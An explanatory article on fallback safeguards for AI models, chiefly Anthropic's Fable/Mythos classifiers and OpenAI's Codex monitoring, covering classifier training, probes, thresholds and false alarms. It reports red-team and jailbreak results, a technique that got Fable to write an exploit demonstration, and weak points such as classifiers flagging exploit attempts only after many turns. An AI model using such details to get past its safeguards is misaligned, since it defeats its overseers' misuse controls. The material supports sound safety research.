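# Fallback safeguards in AI models: false alarms, lost capability and misuse prevention

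## What a fallback safeguard is and why providers use one

With a fallback safeguard, an AI provider screens requests to a capable model and sends the ones that look risky to a weaker model, which answers instead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used this approach across several subject areas when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A few months earlier, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had announced automated screening of cybersecurity requests in Codex, its coding product. Both companies wanted to offer the public a very capable model without giving out the abilities they consider most dangerous.

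The screening can flag ordinary questions. On 10 June 2026, the day after Fable 5 came out, a journalist asked it "What is protein?" and the system moved the conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, the next most capable model in Anthropic's range. The journalist described this in Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* and added that Fable was answering the question normally by the time the article appeared.

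Fable 5 was the primary model in that exchange, the one the user had selected. A safeguard classifier, a separate and smaller AI system that reads requests and outputs, placed the question in a restricted area, biology. This decision, called a flag, stopped Fable from replying, regardless of Fable's own judgement of the question. Opus 4.8 replied instead, which is the fallback.

Anthropic had deliberately made the biology classifier that broad. It explained in its launch post that most requests related to biology and chemistry would go to Opus 4.8 for the time being, because it had prioritized an early release over precise safeguards. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) put this more strongly, saying that the company had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked.

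The protein question was therefore a false positive, or false alarm, which is a flag on content that the safeguard is not meant to stop. The classifier correctly classified the question as biology, and Anthropic had drawn the boundary around nearly all of biology. Anthropic uses the term "safety margin" for the band of probably harmless requests that it knowingly blocks, and it counts flags in that band as false positives, along with the classifier's mistakes. A false negative is a failure to flag restricted content. For a given classifier, a wider boundary generally means fewer false negatives and more false positives.

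At launch, Anthropic said that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions on average. A session usually means one continuous stretch of work with a model, such as a single chat, and may contain one request or hundreds.

### Why hand a request to a weaker model

Providers are concerned about uplift, which means help with causing damage beyond what a person could get from other sources, such as a search engine. Anthropic's main concerns with Fable 5 were cyberattacks and biological weapons. The underlying model is very good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and it can combine the stages of a cyberattack, from reconnaissance to movement through a victim's network. Anthropic also concluded from its capability assessments that the model could give significant uplift to someone developing a biological weapon.

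Some of the evidence behind that worry comes from a biology test in which Anthropic asked several models to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of an adeno-associated virus's outer shell, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Models in the same class as Fable did better than specialised protein systems, although Anthropic had not trained them for the task. Someone able to design such shells for medicine might use the same skill on a dangerous virus. However, the test covers only one step, and Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting. The test does not show how much of a whole weapons project the model could carry out.

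Shell design is also a dual-use capability, one that serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Cybersecurity has many such capabilities. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which might come from a programmer who wants to patch the code or from an intruder who wants to break into it. Medicine has older examples. Scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine, and they developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic points out that people with harmful aims know about this ambiguity and can present dangerous work as ordinary research.

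A provider often can't tell from the wording of a request whether it is safe to answer, and if it knows little about the person asking, it has to judge largely by topic. Some users will also try a jailbreak, a way of prompting that gets past a model's safeguards. Anthropic expects persistent attempts because the abilities behind the safeguards are worth money to criminals. Both problems lead providers to restrict more topics, including many where nearly everyone asking has a good reason.

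Refusing every request in an area that large would leave many people with no answer, whereas a fallback lets an earlier model respond. The new danger in Fable 5 comes from what it can do that the models already available to the public could not, so an answer from one of those models adds little to what an attacker could already get. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* went further and described Opus 4.8 as lacking the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic made a more modest claim that is easier to defend, describing Opus 5, which later took over the biology requests, as unable to give a malicious user as much help as Fable. The Opus models also have their own safeguards, which may block a request after it falls back.

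A fallback gives attackers and legitimate experts the same weaker model, so it hinders both. The further that model falls short of Fable at virology, the more an attacker and a virologist lose. Someone who asks what protein is loses almost nothing regardless of the gap, since any recent model can answer that.

Anthropic could also have held Fable back until the biology classifier was more precise. It estimates that this would have delayed general access by weeks or months, and it presents the early release as a benefit to users in every other field. The company also had a commercial interest in releasing early, because it could start selling the model to the public sooner. Axios reported that Fable 5 went on sale at double the price of the Opus models.

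At launch, the classifiers also screened for distillation, the large-scale extraction of a model's abilities to train a competing model. The argument from weapons and hacking fits this restriction less well. Anthropic said it was concerned that rivals in authoritarian countries would release copies with near-frontier abilities and no proper safeguards. That is a safety argument, but restricting distillation also protects Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and outsiders can't easily separate the two motives.

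### Refusals, blocks and limited releases

A fallback is different from a refusal by the model itself. Developers train models to decline certain requests, and in those cases the model processes the request and writes the refusal. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes both methods. The company trained GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, to refuse clearly malicious requests such as stealing credentials, and it also runs classifiers that send suspicious traffic to the less cyber-capable GPT-5.2. Because the classifier is separate, a provider can rewrite and retrain it without changing the main model, as Anthropic did with its biology safeguards in August 2026. The terms are not always used this way, however, and Anthropic's billing rules use "refusals" for requests that a classifier has stopped.

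An outright block also starts with a classifier, but no other model takes over. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic blocks attempts to extract Fable's hidden reasoning. The same request can lead to a fallback for one customer and a block for another. The Claude apps switch models automatically by default, but if a user turns this off, a flag pauses the conversation. Developers using Anthropic's programming interface have to set up fallbacks themselves, and until they do, a flagged request stops.

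A limited release restricts which customers can use a model, rather than which requests it answers. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, its first model in this class, only to Project Glasswing, a programme for a small group of cyber defenders and companies that run critical software. Nobody else could use the model, even for harmless questions. With a fallback safeguard, everyone can use the model, but the provider withholds it on certain topics. Many providers now combine the two approaches through trusted access, which gives people or organisations that pass a check looser safeguards than the general public gets.

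### One model under two names

Fable and Mythos are the clearest example of that mixture. They share one set of weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions calls them "two configurations" of a single language model, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) says they differ in their level of safeguards. Fable has the full set and is available to general users, while Mythos has some safeguards lifted and is available to customers Anthropic has vetted.

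Offering one model under two names, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, addresses a difficulty with dual-use abilities. A hospital's security team may need exactly the skill that Anthropic does not want to give to strangers, and training that skill out of the model would have taken it from the security team as well. Because the classifiers sit outside the model's weights, Anthropic can keep the skill in the model, block most people from using it and give a few people access. A Fable user who never triggers a flag is therefore not using a reduced model. Anthropic describes Fable 5's performance in sessions with no fallback as effectively the same as that of Mythos 5.

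A Mythos model can still have safeguards, although some press coverage has suggested otherwise. Gangwar (2026) wrote in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that Mythos 5.2 does not have the cybersecurity and biology safeguards of Fable 5.2. Anthropic described the previous version, Mythos 5.1, more precisely, as having safeguards designed to leave room for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Which safeguards Anthropic lifts has also depended on the customer. At the June launch, Glasswing partners got the model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, while the planned programme for biologists was to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cybersecurity ones. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude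 Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI reached a similar result without a second model name. Customers who lost access to GPT-5.3-Codex because of its monitoring could regain it by joining Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme in which individuals verify their identity and companies request access for a whole team. At the time, OpenAI applied many of its checks to whole accounts, but it planned to check single requests instead in most cases. An account-level check can move a user's unrelated work to the weaker model too.

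### Sequence of events

- Before Fable, Anthropic had long used classifiers to block a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons.
- On 5 February 2026 OpenAI announced automated monitoring of cybersecurity use for GPT-5.3-Codex, the model whose high-risk traffic it reroutes to GPT-5.2.
- On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with fallback to Opus 4.8, and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners.
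- On 12 June Anthropic suspended both models for all users, after a reported way around Fable's safeguards led the US government to impose export controls that the company could not apply selectively.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), with an improved cybersecurity classifier that also flagged more harmless coding requests.
- On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier, which in its own testing cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.
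- On 1 September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with further changes that, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), would give some users roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session.
- On 9 November Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again as one model with two levels of safeguards.

Fable 5.2 restricts offensive cybersecurity techniques, a large fraction of dual-use biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models. Flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8, and the others go to Opus 5. Both are older than Opus 5.5, which Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* recommends for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A flagged user therefore drops more than one step down the range. Model switching has also spread beyond Fable. Anthropic now has separate help articles on why Claude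 switches models in conversations with Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5.

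## How classifiers decide which requests to flag

A safeguard classifier scores how likely a conversation is to contain restricted content, and the system flags the conversation when the score passes a set threshold. Researchers at Anthropic described how they build such classifiers in two papers, published in January 2025 and January 2026. Fable's cybersecurity safeguards follow the design in the 2026 paper.

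### From written rules to a trained classifier

Developers first write down what the classifier should flag and what it should let through. Anthropic calls this document a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) includes the one the team used for chemical weapons. Its restricted side covers obtaining, making and weaponising a class of tightly controlled chemicals. Its permitted side is much longer and includes common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and fireworks, and school laboratory work. It also includes crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because the team wanted this classifier to detect only chemical weapons.

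Training on examples of permitted topics improved the detection of attacks by over 40%, probably because the researchers limited how many false alarms a classifier could raise. A classifier that confuses harmless chemistry with the dangerous kind needs a higher threshold to stay within that limit, so it misses more attacks.

The team then used a language model without the usual training to refuse harmful requests to turn the rules into example conversations. The model wrote some questions and answers that the rules allowed and others that they prohibited. The team discarded accidental refusals and made variants of the examples by translating them, rewording them or adding known jailbreaks. They also mixed in ordinary harmless conversations, which came from contractors rather than customers.

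Anthropic started with a collection of prohibited exchanges for Fable's cybersecurity classifiers, according to its system card for the June release. It added simulated jailbreaks and attacks written by automated systems. It also gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks that the model does by itself, because widespread abuse depends on them. The biology classifier starts from a constitution, and experts inside and outside the company commented on the new rules before Anthropic retrained it in August.

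During training, a language model learns to predict whether each example is labelled harmful or harmless. Sharma and colleagues started with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant. Versions with assistant training made worse classifiers, probably because they had already learned a broader definition of harm. For example, they might treat all discussion of explosives as dangerous even when the constitution restricted only chemical weapons.

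Finally, the developers test the classifier on harmless traffic to count false positives and on attacks to count false negatives. Sharma and colleagues used 5,000 real conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and a large set of automated attacks built with methods they kept out of the training data. Fewer than 5% of the attacks succeeded with the classifiers in place, compared with 86% without them. The classifiers refused an additional 0.38% of the ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

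The 86% figure probably overstates how easily an ordinary attacker would have succeeded, because the researchers kept only attacks that had already worked on a model with no safety training. They also replayed a sample of attempts by human red teamers, people invited to attack a system to find its weaknesses. These attempts succeeded about 14% of the time against the model with only its normal safety training. Adding a check on inputs cut this to 2%, and adding one on outputs cut it to 0.5%. The red teamers had tailored their questions to a system with classifiers, which probably lowers all three figures.

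### One request in the live system

Suppose a user asks Fable why a program keeps crashing. This is ordinary debugging, but some crashes come from flaws that an attacker could exploit, so the answer could include restricted information.

Before Fable writes anything, it processes the question along with the rest of the conversation. This produces activations, the internal numbers a model uses to represent what it reads. A probe, a very simple classifier, converts the activations into a score. If the score is low, Fable starts to answer. If it is high, the system passes the exchange to a separate language model trained as a classifier, then combines the two scores to decide whether to flag the request. A flag at this point stops the request before the user sees any output.

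The checks continue while Fable answers. Models write in tokens, each a word or part of a word, and chat apps display them as they arrive, so the output check has to run before the answer is complete. Sharma and colleagues trained their output classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the complete answer would be harmful. They then tested it on 10,000 outputs from attacks, looking at what users would have seen before the cut-off. The classifier stopped the text too late in 117 cases, or about 1.2%.

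Checking a stream can also make false alarms more likely in long answers. A single flag ends the answer, so the result depends on the highest score at any point rather than on the average. If *z* is the classifier's raw score at each token and σ converts it to a probability, the estimate after *t* tokens is the maximum of σ(*z*₁), …, σ(*z*ₜ). This maximum can't fall as the answer gets longer, and each extra token is another chance for a stray high score. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reduced the problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++* by averaging the probe's raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and using a running average in live use.

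### Why there are two stages

Running a language model over every conversation takes a lot of computation, and most conversations are plainly harmless. A lighter check can clear those and leave the rest to the language model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to Viola and Jones's 2001 work on detecting objects in images, where a layer that needed little computation quickly rejected the vast majority of candidates. The lighter check can be oversensitive because its false alarms lead to a second check rather than a refusal.

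Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate input check with an "exchange classifier", which reads each answer alongside the question that prompted it, because some answers look harmless without the question. This roughly halved the rate at which red teamers found serious weaknesses, but it cost 50% more to run than the older system. Putting a smaller language model in front of it, along with other engineering improvements, made the system 5.4 times cheaper. The final design used a probe as the first stage instead, which made it about eight times cheaper still.

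The probe needs so little computation because the main model has already computed the activations. It only multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability: *p* = σ(*w*·*a* + *b*), where *a* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. Cunningham and colleagues gave an example using two of Google's open models. A probe on the larger model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while running the smaller model as a separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

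Training the probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole conversations. Two conversations may share a harmless opening, with only one later turning harmful. Standard training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening. The researchers therefore gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. This lets the probe score a harmless opening as harmless and heavily penalises confident false alarms.

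For exchanges that reach the second stage, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's raw score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. The team ran the system for a month on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without affecting users' answers. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05% of queries. The second stage therefore cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges the probe sent it.

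### How the two generations compare

| | Sharma and colleagues | Cunningham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks | Under 5% of automated attacks, down from 86% | One high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 human attempts |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | 0.38 percentage points more | 0.05% of queries |
| Added computing cost | 23.7% | About 1% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a plain-language summary, gives the figure of about 1%, which applies to traffic on Claude Opus 4. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The attack figures can't be compared directly, because one is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks and the other is the number of vulnerabilities people found through their own attempts.

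The refusal figures are also less comparable than they look. Anthropic describes the change from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But when Cunningham and colleagues tested their own version of the older design on production traffic, it refused 0.073% of queries, which would make the drop about a third. The two-stage system without a probe refused even fewer, at 0.036%. The newer design improves more clearly on compute use and resistance to attack.

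Strong protection can come with a very high refusal rate. Sharma and colleagues tested an early prototype with about 183 active red teamers, who spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on it. None found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly all dangerous questions in a field, but the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. Anthropic's later summary mentions one universal jailbreak from a bug bounty, which pays people to report weaknesses.

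False alarm rates can also be much higher in particular fields than on average. The improved chemical weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, but 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder science test. Sharma and colleagues suggest that judging complex technical material takes more expertise than a small classifier has. Larger classifiers generally raised fewer false alarms on these questions, which supports that explanation.

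The breadth of the rules probably matters too. When the team applied their improved method to a different constitution, which covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones, the false positive rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%, up from 0.38%. The training data also differed, so the wider subject matter may not explain the whole increase. Both papers tested rules about weapons of mass destruction, while Fable's rules cover large parts of several professions, so the papers' low refusal rates are weak evidence of how often Fable's classifiers flag harmless work.

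### What Fable's classifiers cover

Anthropic's new classifiers for Fable cover five areas, in addition to the narrower chemical and biological weapons classifiers that it runs on all its recent frontier models:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware, attack tools or exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a vulnerability
- much of dual-use biology and chemistry, including virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design
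- distillation
- attempts to extract the model's reasoning
- a narrow set of tasks in developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train a model across many machines, designing AI chips, and writing low-level code for certain unusual chips

Unlike the restrictions on weapons and hacking, the one on frontier AI development exists because Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards. The company's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a classifier can also stop people willing to break those terms.

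Cybersecurity has the most detailed public rules. The Hacker News (2026) reported that at launch the classifier covered offensive work in general, including reconnaissance and moving between machines inside a network. After the model's return in July, Anthropic published four categories that it trains the classifiers to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware development, hiding from security software | Block |
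| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted people |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

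Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly practise some of the prohibited techniques, including ways of hiding from security software, but says it blocks them because they are common in real attacks and could do great harm. An analyst can therefore use Fable to take malware apart but not to modify it for a test. The cybersecurity classifiers don't cover fraud without malware, cheating in games or automated collection of data from websites, although separate classifiers cover some of these activities.

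### Text the user never wrote

The classifiers check everything the model reads. According to Anthropic, this includes memory (information the app has saved from earlier conversations), files, web search results and content from connectors, which link the model to outside services. A user might ask for a summary of a folder that contains a toxicology report, or search for news of a cyberattack and get a page of technical detail. This material could cause a flag even though the request was harmless.

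Earlier conversation, attached documents and standing instructions can shape a model's answer just as a typed message can, so the provider has a reason to check them too. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges on Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues found that inputs averaged about 19,300 tokens and outputs about 600. Few people type messages anywhere near 19,300 tokens long, so most of the input was probably this other material. A user whose request is flagged may have trouble telling which part of the input caused the flag.

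### How OpenAI's monitoring differs

OpenAI also uses two tiers. As OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes it, the monitor combines a broad check for cybersecurity content with a classifier that reasons about what it has found. It covers prompts, outputs and tool calls, which are the commands a model sends to other software. OpenAI sorts this activity into three levels:

- low-risk dual use, meaning legitimate or educational work that someone could plausibly misuse
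- high-risk dual use, such as complex exploitation or large-scale scanning that stops short of causing damage
- harmful actions, such as producing working malware or stealing data from other people's systems

OpenAI's default for penetration testers is less restrictive than Fable's. Logged-in users can do high-risk dual-use work with GPT-5.3-Codex, subject to monitoring, and those who do it frequently must verify their identity to keep access.

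OpenAI's first tier for biology is a fast classifier that checks only whether content is related to biology, according to a passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote. Anthropic's researchers built their first stage to detect jailbreak attempts instead. A crude topic filter does little harm to users when a more careful classifier makes the final decision, but Fable's launch safeguards flagged requests for little more than being about biology.

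OpenAI also keeps a running total of risk for each account, issues strikes and refers cases to expert reviewers. It reasons that serious cyber operations are sustained campaigns, so it is better to assess the whole operation than each action. Anthropic also analyses patterns of misuse afterwards, but a Fable fallback depends on the content of the conversation. Account history gives OpenAI more evidence about what a person is doing, but it plans to move to checking single requests, which would lose some of that evidence. OpenAI said it planned the move because its trusted access programme might not suit everyone. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had added monitoring that can stop potentially unauthorised activity.

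### Why a single request reveals little about intent

Much of what Fable's cybersecurity classifiers block is the daily work of security professionals. Companies hire testers to break into their networks, and those testers steal passwords and write exploits as a criminal would. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation. A request doesn't reliably show either, because an intruder can also claim to have permission and the classifier can't check the claim from the text alone.

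Other boundaries depend on what the model finds. Anthropic wants Fable to help people find software vulnerabilities that other widely available models could also find, but wants to block searches for vulnerabilities those models could not find. A request to check code for security flaws looks the same in both cases, so the classifier would have to estimate how hard a flaw is to find, perhaps before anyone knows what the flaw is.

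Whether a request should be flagged can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A model that could find it before then would have given an attacker something new, whereas today every scanner detects it.

Harm may also emerge only from a series of steps. OpenAI reports testing GPT-6 Astra on high-severity cases in which the danger comes from the broader context rather than an explicit request. Anthropic reports in its system card that Fable's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts at ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. However, the classifiers flagged these attempts only after an average of 27 turns, in each of which the model acts and receives a result. 10a Labs, an outside company that spent about 20 hours attacking the classifiers,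 found that they responded to risky keywords and also to the overall pattern of an operation once enough pieces had appeared together.

Waiting for that pattern gives the classifier better evidence, but the model may have done part of the work by then. Flagging earlier leaves less time for harm, but the classifier then has to rely on steps that an ordinary programmer might also take.

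## Where the threshold is set

The provider chooses the score at which a classifier flags a request. Lowering this threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, unless the developers improve the classifier.

Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *ConformalGuard*, measured this trade-off in email screening. They kept Claude Sonnet 4's scores for each email but applied a stricter test for acting on them. False alarms fell from 4.0% of legitimate emails to 0.8%, but the share of unwanted emails the system caught also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%.

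Signal detection theory gives a way to tell a change of threshold from a change in the classifier. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to refusals. Let *d* be the share of harmful requests that a system stops and *f* the share of harmless ones, and let *z* convert each share into a position on a normal curve. Then:

- separation = *z*(*d*) − *z*(*f*)
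- threshold = −½ [*z*(*d*) + *z*(*f*)]

For the email figures, the separation is about 3.3 before the change and 3.6 after it, while the threshold rises from 0.1 to 0.6. The underlying scores were identical, so the small difference in separation probably arises because real scores don't follow the normal curves the formulas assume.

A better classifier separates harmful from harmless content more clearly, so it can reduce both false alarms and missed misuse. For example, Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that made serious weaknesses harder to find and roughly halved refusals on live traffic, to 0.038%.

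*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 language models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones (*r* = −0.032). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. This may be because the models differ in how well they separate harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as in how cautious they are. A provider therefore can't assume that a high refusal rate means strong protection. The trade-off still applies when a provider adjusts the threshold of a single classifier.

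The trade-off also looks steeper on some test prompts than on others. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tried a range of thresholds on one filter. Few prompts from AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, got an answer across most of the range. The harmful prompts in XSTest are harder to tell from innocent ones, and many more of them got through as the threshold rose. A provider that tested only on blatant requests could wrongly conclude that a looser threshold would let through few additional harmful requests.

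### Anthropic's safety margin

Anthropic explains its choice of threshold with a diagram that arranges cybersecurity requests from harmless to harmful. Ambiguous requests, such as finding vulnerabilities, are in the middle, and clearly dangerous ones, such as building a chain of exploits, are at the far end. Anthropic sets the threshold before the ambiguous requests begin, which leaves a safety margin between the threshold and the clearly dangerous requests but means that a request passes only if it looks very clearly safe.

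For Fable 5, Anthropic set the classifiers to flag a wider range of harmless requests than for any earlier model. It wanted more confidence that they would catch harmful requests, because the model's hacking skills make it unusually attractive to attackers. Anthropic set the biology classifiers to flag an even wider range, saying that misuse in that field could be catastrophic.

The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a weak jailbreak. Many jailbreaks unlock only one behaviour. A minor jailbreak may get past the classifier only for requests inside the margin, which were probably harmless anyway. A more serious jailbreak unlocks a specific harmful behaviour, and the margin offers little protection against a universal jailbreak.

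The June export controls arose from an incident in which Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic tested weaker models, including the fallback model Opus 4.8, and found that they could identify the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tried could write the demonstration. It concluded that the technique had exposed only borderline behaviour that the safeguards blocked out of caution. Anthropic had an interest in presenting the incident as minor, but the comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the attacker would have gained little.

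Even so, the classifier that Anthropic added before Fable 5 returned in July blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also raises more false alarms on coding. The margin can serve as a buffer against minor jailbreaks only if the provider, and any government watching it, will tolerate some of them. Patching every breach of the margin as if it were a breach of the core restrictions increases false alarms and does little to reduce harm.

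A provider can widen its margin and still have fewer false alarms than before. Anthropic chose a wider margin for Fable 5.1 because the model was better at hacking, yet it reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. Anthropic was still refining the classifiers and had changed the rules to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. The number of harmless requests inside a margin depends on the rules, how well the classifier separates harmless requests from harmful ones, and how cautious the provider is.

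### When a flag is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a provider should flag a request. Let *p* be the probability that the request is misuse, *c* the value that a harmless user loses through a flag, and *H* the harm that a flag averts if the user is malicious. The expected benefit of flagging is *pH*, and the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c*. Flagging is worthwhile when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*c*, which rearranges to:

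*p* > *c* / (*c* + *H*)

If a missed attack does 999 times as much damage as a false alarm, the provider should flag any request with at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of being an attack, including requests that are 99.9% likely to be harmless. A safety margin is therefore reasonable when missed attacks do more damage than false alarms, and the dispute is over how large that difference in damage is.

With a fallback, both quantities are differences between two models:

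- *c* = value of the primary model's answer to a harmless user − value of the fallback model's answer
- *H* = damage a malicious user could do with the primary model's answer − damage with the fallback model's answer

A fallback model that serves harmless users well and gives malicious users little help justifies flagging more requests than outright refusal would. Suppose, with invented figures, that it gives harmless users 90% of the value and malicious users 20% of the harmful help. Compared with outright refusal, *c* falls to a tenth and *H* to four fifths. The ratio of *c* to *H* therefore falls to an eighth, and the cut-off falls by about the same factor.

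In its launch post, Anthropic called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal". It concluded in the September system card that Fable 5.1 gives no uplift on cyber tasks relative to Opus 4.8, because the classifiers fired consistently across Fable 5.1's capability tests and Opus 4.8 handled the tasks instead.

The argument is weaker for specialists, because a fallback hinders both them and attackers. If it halves the help that a penetration tester and an intruder each get, *c* and *H* are both half what they would be with a refusal, so the threshold stays the same. For a question like "What is protein?", *c* and *H* are both close to zero, so even the small nuisance of switching models can outweigh the benefit.

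A single cut-off also treats the stakes as similar for every request. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), which studies when an AI assistant should act without being asked, makes the general point that a fixed probability threshold may not be optimal when other features of the decision vary. Writing ransomware and scanning a public website are both cybersecurity requests, but a provider should accept a much smaller chance of misuse for ransomware.

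*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) proposes estimating these stakes for each request. Experts rate how much of an attack the answer would carry out, how harmful that attack would be and how much expertise the answer supplies. The framework weighs these ratings against the defensive benefit and how often legitimate users make such requests. The experts ignore the user's stated purpose because attackers can lie about it. The researchers found that three leading models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different introduction.

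### An invented example with rare misuse

Suppose a provider receives 10 million requests, 100 of them malicious, and can choose between two thresholds for the same classifier. These figures are invented.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious requests caught, out of 100 | 95 | 80 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Share of harmless requests flagged | 0.5% | 0.1% |
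| Share of flags that are correct | 0.19% | 0.79% |
| False alarms per malicious request caught | 526 | 125 |

The strict threshold catches 15 more malicious requests than the looser one and causes 40,000 more false alarms, or about 2,700 for each extra catch. Its overall average is lower, at 526 false alarms per catch, because it includes the easier cases that the looser threshold already catches with few false alarms. The choice between the two settings should depend on the number of false alarms for each extra catch.

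This agrees with the formula. Among the requests that only the strict threshold flags, 15 in 40,015 are malicious, or about 0.037%. Flagging them is worthwhile if *H* is at least about 2,700 times *c*. If each false alarm costs a user the equivalent of 50 cents, each additional malicious request caught must prevent more than about $1,300 of damage. Stopping a ransomware attack on a hospital would easily prevent that much, but stopping a teenager from scanning a school website probably would not.

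Under 0.2% of the strict threshold's flags are correct, even though the classifier catches 95% of malicious requests and passes 99.5% of harmless ones. Malicious requests are so rare that the 0.5% of harmless requests flagged by mistake far outnumber them. One flag is therefore very weak evidence against the person who triggered it, so a provider can more easily defend sending the request to another model than suspending the person's account. The low share of correct flags doesn't show that the threshold is wrong.

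Similar figures appear in research on other kinds of detection. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) considers 100,000 hypothetical interactions, of which 1% are attacks, and a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interrupts 1% of honest interactions. The defence stops 900 attacks and interrupts 990 honest interactions, so slightly under half of its interventions are correct. If attacks were ten times rarer, the defence would have to cut its false alarm rate tenfold to keep that proportion.

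*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors for noticing when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One scored well on a standard measure of separating attacks from normal cases, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. If 0.1% of cases were attacks, about 0.4% of its alerts would be correct.

The share of correct alerts also depended on the kind of harmless traffic. With attacks still at 2% of cases, 11.7% of alerts were correct when the other cases were plainly harmless, but only 3.9% were correct when those cases all resembled attacks. For Fable's classifiers, the harmless requests that most resemble attacks come from security professionals and biologists, so a false alarm rate averaged over all users could be far lower than the rate these users experience.

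### What the calculation leaves out

Providers don't know the rate of misuse, because they can't count the malicious requests that their systems miss. In the invented example, if 1,000 requests were malicious and the classifier caught the same proportions, the strict threshold would add about 270 false alarms for each extra malicious request it caught. If only 10 were malicious, it would add about 27,000. A provider whose estimate of the rate could be ten times too high or too low is therefore just as unsure how much harm each extra catch must prevent to justify the strict threshold.

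Providers also have little evidence on *H*, although researchers can measure part of it. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (*CyberDualEval*, 2026) graded proofs of concept, which are minimal demonstrations that a software flaw is real, by how close each one comes to a usable attack. They then asked two AI models to build exploits, with and without a proof of concept to start from. At the highest of the four grades, starting from a proof of concept raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 out of 27, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. This comparison directly estimates how much a particular answer helps with the next step of an attack, but it doesn't put a value on the damage.

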